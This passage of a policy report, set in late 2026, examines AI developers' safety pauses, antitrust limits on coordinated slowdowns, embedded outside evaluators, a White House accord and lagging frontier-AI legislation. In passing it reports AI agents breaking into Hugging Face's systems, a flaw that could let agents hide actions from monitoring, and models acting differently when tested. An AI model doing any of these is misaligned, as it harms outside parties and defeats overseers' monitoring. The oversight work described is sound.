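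**Anthropic's next model, November to January.** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei says no incident or credible suspicion of one led to the decision. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and building new computing systems to protect its model weights. It has also paused the general release of some newer models until it has better classifiers to stop misuse. Both measures were still in force at the start of December 2026.

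### What made the companies stop

| Decision | Length | Did an incident come first? | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back | About 4 months | No | Release |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks, longer for one run | Yes | Some training |
| Anthropic's risky environments | Several weeks | Yes | Some training and testing |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Yes | Training, testing and internal use |
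| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Open-ended | Failed internal tests | Release |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | No, by its own account | Pretraining |

Companies that paused training usually did so because something had already gone wrong. An incident makes it expensive to continue as well as to pause, since a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems risks lawsuits, investigations and another break-in. A pause in those circumstances is weak evidence that the company would stop for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

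Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the best evidence that a company might give up time for safety, but the delay was partly commercial. According to NDTV, Anthropic said in its prospectus that the delay was meant to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Amodei also gave alignment as a reason in an essay five weeks later. Protecting the weights is important for safety, but they are also the company's most valuable property, and any company might accept a six-week delay to protect them.

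The training pauses were also short. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, not counting the extra time for its largest run. Even if they had stopped all its progress, they would have set it back only about one point on Epoch AI's index at the recent pace. Anthropic's six-week pause may set it back more than it would have in the past. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as three months did before.

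Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, though it restricted access at first. Both companies must have done most of the work before OpenAI stopped, so they weren't exploiting the pause, but the releases show why a company fears stopping even briefly. By late October, thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model on offer. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, during its own delay. A delay in pretraining affects products that are still months away, so it is easier to bear than holding back a finished model.

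### Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic had been on the stock market for 11 days when Amodei published his essay on November 30. Its shares then rose by 15.9%, to $106.45, increasing the company's market value by roughly $190 billion. This suggests that investors did not think the delay would do serious harm.

That doesn't show that investors reward caution. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists three other possible causes: speculation about strong November sales, reports of a coming announcement on encryption, and the shares' entry into global MSCI indexes at that day's close. Funds that track those indexes had to buy. The price had also been unstable, with a low of $73.85 five days earlier, and it slipped the next day.

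Investors also knew about the delay before they bought their first shares, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it was putting off pretraining "for more than a month". The essay added the dates, the possibility of an extension and some further safety measures, including a 14-day waiting period before new models help to build their successors. The share price shows at most that none of this set off a sell-off. It can't show how investors would react to a delay of six months, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

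### Can anyone check a pause?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company alone also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay might have barely slowed it down.

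People raised similar doubts about the summer's pauses. In August, Siegler listed the cynical explanations: the companies might want to shut out competitors or limit their spending before going public, or they might be short of computing capacity. He also thought they might be afraid of what they were seeing. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these explanations apart.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the delay hurt the company. RogerDearnaley points to the researchers it is moving from capabilities to safety, and Amodei writes of "costly delays" in launching models. Willingness to take a loss is a sensible test of sincerity, since a company that only wanted good publicity would choose a less damaging way to get it. But outsiders can't measure this loss either. They would need to know how many researchers moved, what those researchers would otherwise have done, and whether the chips stood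 idle. thezvi, who supports much of Amodei's plan, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

There are better reasons to believe that some delay took place. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would speak out if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the pause, but it may have delayed progress by much less than six weeks.

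OpenAI's September pause was prompted by an incident and had a definite end, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's word. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

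Embedded evaluators could check future pauses if they had access to a company's training schedule and computing records. They would need to see the schedule before the company announced a delay, because otherwise the company could make up the original date.

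## Agreements between American companies

A company can pause more easily if its rivals pause too. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted by Axios, said in July 2026 that "we must coordinate to slow down". But American antitrust law, which protects competition, may forbid companies from agreeing to pause. By December the companies had instead taken steps that require no agreement on speed. Two had let in outside evaluators, and six had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

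### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are the classic example of these. A joint pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would promise each other not to develop or release products.

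The law covers agreements, so a company that pauses by its own decision is fairly safe. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a joint scheme, and the legal risk differs between them:

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk, since nobody has agreed to anything.
2. Developers agree to pause under set conditions. A court might condemn this outright.
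3. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
4. The law requires developers to test their models and pause if they find dangerous abilities. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

For the second version to work, companies would need firm commitments, notice of each other's test failures, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also prove an illegal agreement.

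Safety may not be a good enough defence. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, whose worst risks fall on people outside any sale. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more confident. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition, and that the law protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint purpose. A company that relied on these arguments and lost could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

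The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay. They also claim that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking for regulation.

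A company can praise a proposal without agreeing to carry it out, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that the companies had no deal yet. But the suit shows how quickly private plaintiffs would challenge a real agreement.

### Information, standards and speed

Companies take the least antitrust risk when they share safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical data on cyber threats were unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful template for sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences, as long as companies leave out prices, costs, output and strategic plans. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for example, were already working together against Chinese distillation by April 2026, according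 to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said only that his staff monitored such things.

Common safety standards are riskier because they affect the product. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have talked instead about developing joint safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect.

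A standard can also be illegal because it is too low. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the antitrust division, sees a similar legal risk for AI companies that agree not to adopt some safety measure. It is therefore safer for companies to agree on a minimum that any of them may exceed.

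An agreement on speed carries the greatest antitrust risk. Mondaq's list of sensitive subjects includes release dates, spending on training, model capabilities and the pace of innovation, all of which companies would need to discuss to slow down together. If one company instead warns another about a dangerous ability and each then separately decides to delay its model, the public waits just as long as it would under an agreement, but the companies have a much better defence. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust cases may also deter useful cooperation such as joint testing.

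### Ways to make an agreement lawful

| Route | Who has to act | What companies get | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Its view on whether it would challenge a specific plan | Lawsuits by customers or states |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | General advice on acceptable cooperation | Lawsuits by customers or states |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Immunity for the conduct the law describes | Disputes over what the law covers |
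| Legal duty to pause | Congress, or an agency with power from Congress | A rule to obey instead of an agreement to defend | Congress may never pass it |

The first two routes are the quickest. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting", and in September 2026 his department was reportedly considering new guidance. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but it doesn't bind them, and it wouldn't stop the lawsuits that subscribers have already filed.

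Amodei wants the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The agencies can promise not to bring a case themselves, but as Mondaq explains, they cannot create a new exemption by interpreting the law; that takes an act of Congress. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on October 7 that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

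Officials of both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thinks existing law is sufficient. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

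Most of them are talking about cooperation on safety, though, and Amodei's second step also includes limits on speed. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Companies that wanted a firm, mutual limit would be unwise to rely on anything less than a statute.

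### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators avoid most of this problem, because each company can decide on its own to admit them. They also see things that outsiders miss by testing only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

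Anthropic was the first to carry out its September promise. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

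The terms for publication were harder to settle. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

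METR is less independent than the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, which Anthropic repeats. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

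In its investigation at Anthropic, METR has already used this access to estimate that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump with Mythos, but the internal models made that hard to believe.

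However, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might stop the acceleration, and METR said that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. Readers therefore know that progress has sped up but can't check the evidence on whether it will keep speeding up.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

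- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models during training to help find and correct faults.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

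Safety researchers immediately complained that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual assessors, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

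OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. It is giving the assessors material that outside testers rarely see, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, whereas the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days there. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

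He seems right. Employees have an advantage partly because they hear informal conversations, which is how an outsider would learn which documents to ask for. None of the four assignments, as OpenAI describes them, is to check whether the company keeps to a promised pause. METR's report on Anthropic came closer, because it measured the pace of development.

### A standards body and a White House accord

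The evaluators so far work under different terms at each company, which makes their findings hard to compare. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler. A common body could give every company the same tests and make it harder for companies to pick a lenient evaluator. Its legal position would depend on what happened after a model failed. A promise by members to stop would look much more like the agreements that antitrust lawyers worry about than a scheme in which the body published the result and each company decided for itself what to do.

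On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic describes its own pledge broadly, as working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets them.

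The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, so no court can order a company to comply and no agency can fine one that doesn't. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that lied about its compliance might get into trouble with investors or regulators, but it could openly abandon the accord without breaking any law. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which keeps its antitrust risk low but means a company could keep every promise in it without slowing down.

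### Would the leaders write rules that protect them?

Ferguson suspects that AI companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". David Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported.

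The danger to competition depends on what the companies agree to. An audit that costs every developer the same amount is a minor expense for Anthropic and perhaps a serious one for a start-up. A limit on how fast the most advanced models improve has nearly the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while newcomers catch up. But the leaders could still benefit, because if they all slowed down, each could spend less on chips and researchers without losing customers to the others. Subscribers might then pay the same for models that improved more slowly.

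The best reply is to have a public body, not the companies, write the rules, exempt small developers and publish its reasons. Felstead, who wants a legal route to joint pauses, agrees that suspicion of the industry is justified and asks only for a narrow mechanism with conditions against ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks. The two sides disagree mostly about who controls the talks and how far they may go.

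### One company outside the agreement

An agreement could also fail if a capable company stays out. Anthropic itself warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the September proposal. He argued that companies already have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive works best for harms that customers notice, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack.

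As with countries, companies that agree to slow down can delay their work by as much as they lead an outsider before it catches up. They can also make their promises conditional. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which would free it to resume if one of them broke away. A conditional promise limits the members' losses but gives the outsider no reason to join, and the outsider may gain customers while the others wait.

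A company is more likely to join an agreement that requires little of it. Meta signed the White House accord, which does not limit the speed of AI development, two weeks after Zuckerberg declined to support a slowdown. A statute would bind Meta and any American start-up that later reached the frontier, whether or not they agreed, but it would not bind developers in China.

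## Why legislation arrives later than the models

A law can bind developers that refuse to join an agreement, but it usually takes a year or more to write, pass and bring into force. AI companies release several models in that time. By December 2026 the European Union and a few American states had laws on frontier models. Congress had passed none, and the federal government relied on a voluntary review with unpublished rules.

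### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain Anthropic's choices. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would give later lawmakers better evidence. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for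 binding rules, and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

This account suits a company that grew very quickly in those years without binding rules. Still, some of the entrenchment that Collingridge warned about has already happened. Nobody can take back the model weights that developers have published, and Anthropic alone has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. A limit on training would have disrupted far fewer plans in 2023 than it would now.

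### Europe's five-year timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI by use and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, but it had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Parliament added some in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the omission obvious.

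| Date | Step in the AI Act | Frontier model of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, from 2020 |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes for rules on general-purpose models | GPT-4, three months old |
| May 2024 | Member states give final approval | GPT-4o, released the same month |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5, released five days later |
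| August 2026 | Commission gains power to enforce those duties | GPT-6 Astra, released from September |

Between Parliament's vote and the start of the duties, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 150. By April 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone, it had reached 159.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or make it withdraw a model from the European market. The Act could therefore delay or stop a release in Europe, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

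The high-risk duties have fallen further behind. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. The delay matters more to employers and banks than to frontier research, because these duties depend on what a system is used for.

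### What the American states require

California tried to act before any serious harm had occurred. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model while it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

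The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so it would have fallen far short of critical harm under SB 1047. But the bill also required developers to report incidents that made such harm more likely, including cases in which a model acted without a user's request. That duty might well have covered the attack. Lawmakers can write a useful reporting rule without knowing exactly what will go wrong, but writing a useful ban without that knowledge is much harder.

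Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It makes development more visible but gives the state no power to block a model.

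Even the visibility that SB 53 provides is limited. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that companies can give the state one document and work from another. They have a reason to do so, because the state can fine them for breaking the promises in their official framework.

New York's RAISE Act also became milder. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If METR's time horizons double every four months, models by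 then will manage tasks about 25 times as long as those they could manage when legislators passed the bill.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which should help outsiders see what developers do without slowing them much.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. The original version offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Because certification would be voluntary, a developer might delay a release to earn it, but could also do without it.

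### Attempts to override the states

Many technology companies want Congress to preempt (override) state AI laws with federal law. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says the aim is a consistent national standard. The first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, included in a 2025 budget bill. It offered no national standard, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

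President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from receiving some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override state AI laws that conflict with them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws.

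No court had settled the question by late November 2026, but federal pressure can influence states without a ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notices to the people affected, before any court ruled.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee passed it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

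### The White House vetting plan

The Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. By May 2026 it was discussing a government review of AI models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary version. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in early August that the framework was ready. The framework took three months from the first reports, far less than any of the laws above.

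TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) explains how the review works:

1. Two security agencies and the Treasury decide which models count as "covered frontier models", mainly because of the cybersecurity risks they pose.
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before release.

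The order forbids officials to use the framework to create mandatory licences or approvals, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. There is some support for this description. Gold (2026), in *White House to meet with top AI companies*, notes that the administration had already prevented or delayed releases of advanced models for safety reasons, while emphasising that participation was voluntary. A company that expects officials to intervene anyway may feel it has little choice but to participate.

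The administration could move quickly partly because it didn't need to persuade Congress or publish its criteria, many of which are classified. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still not public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and Conner found the same on October 13. Large companies had helped draft it, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Stan objects that this favours the large companies (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

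Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that officials planned to exempt lower-cost open models from review. This would spare small developers a review. But Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber skills, so if officials delay a closed model because of a dangerous ability, an open model they never reviewed could soon have the same ability.

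A full 30-day review would delay a new model's public release by a month but, like other release delays, would barely slow research.

### Congress in December 2026

The main House bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which vary with the developer's size. These would take time and staff, but they mostly extend the kind of oversight California already has. In return, the July version would stop states from adding their own obligations in the areas it covers.

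An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. At a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI." Roughly three years separate GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

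On November 19 Trahan outlined a new version that would make federal law a floor, overriding weaker state rules but letting states keep stricter ones. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

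Her position has been stronger since Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November elections. They take control in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. AI's growth has created a large group of voters who want it controlled, even though Collingridge's dilemma suggests that control gets harder as a technology spreads.

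But Trump can still veto a bill, and none of the three speakers on Keith's panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. The AI measures closest to passing in December 2026 are the chip controls in the defence bill, which would restrict China's access to compute but not American developers' research.

### How American officials use the argument from China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned most often about China getting ahead on AI. In June 2026 he called this America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg interpreted this as a message to Americans who oppose data centres near their homes (*US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Trump had made the same point about data centres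 in late August. Bessent also used the warning to argue against a pause, saying "China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, applied the argument about competition with China to AI regulation more broadly. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, he warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said that the companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). When Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

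The argument is much stronger against some of these proposals than others. Data centres supply compute, which is America's main advantage. If the Institute for Progress is right about how capability depends on compute, halving American compute would cut the lead by about three months. A long moratorium could eliminate the lead. But neither Johnson nor Bessent has explained how a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident would let China catch up.

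Amodei answered the argument in November. According to thezvi's summary, he wrote that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. thezvi thinks that advantage allows even more caution than Amodei suggests. A new cross-party caucus in the House also says it wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

Bessent himself accepts that some safeguards are compatible with competing against China. He told a House committee that the administration wanted both innovation and safety, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In November he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It would be hard for him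 to hold that view and also argue that testing models before release would by itself lose the race.

### The case against moving fast

A better objection to quick legislation than the one about China is that legislators may write a rule into law before they know what it should say. For example, SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's Utah bill all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because training compute is fairly easy to measure and roughly indicates how capable a model is. But as developers find more efficient methods, a model below the threshold can match one that was above it a few years earlier. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore becomes stronger with time.

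Europe's postponement is clearer evidence for waiting than Colorado's decision to replace its law within two years. European legislators set deadlines before anyone had written the standards that companies needed in order to comply. Colorado's experience also seems to support waiting, but the state faced two lawsuits, so the reversal doesn't show that the original rules would have failed.

Regulators may also lack expertise. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants a strong federal law but questions whether existing agencies have the knowledge and coordination to oversee AI. Gold reported that just before the companies' August meeting with officials, it was still unclear which part of the administration would lead the White House review. Schruers says lawmakers can't usefully require audits until they define what auditors should measure.

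Schruers argues that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from a state to avoid them. His example is laws that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it needs to do so. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that damages start-ups. Bessent also warned Congress not to let the large laboratories capture the regulators.

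This is a serious objection to broad rules on everyday uses of AI but a weaker one to laws on frontier models, which mostly exempt small companies. The heaviest duties in Fiefia's bill applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little indication of what a frontier law would cost.

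### Rules that can change faster than statutes

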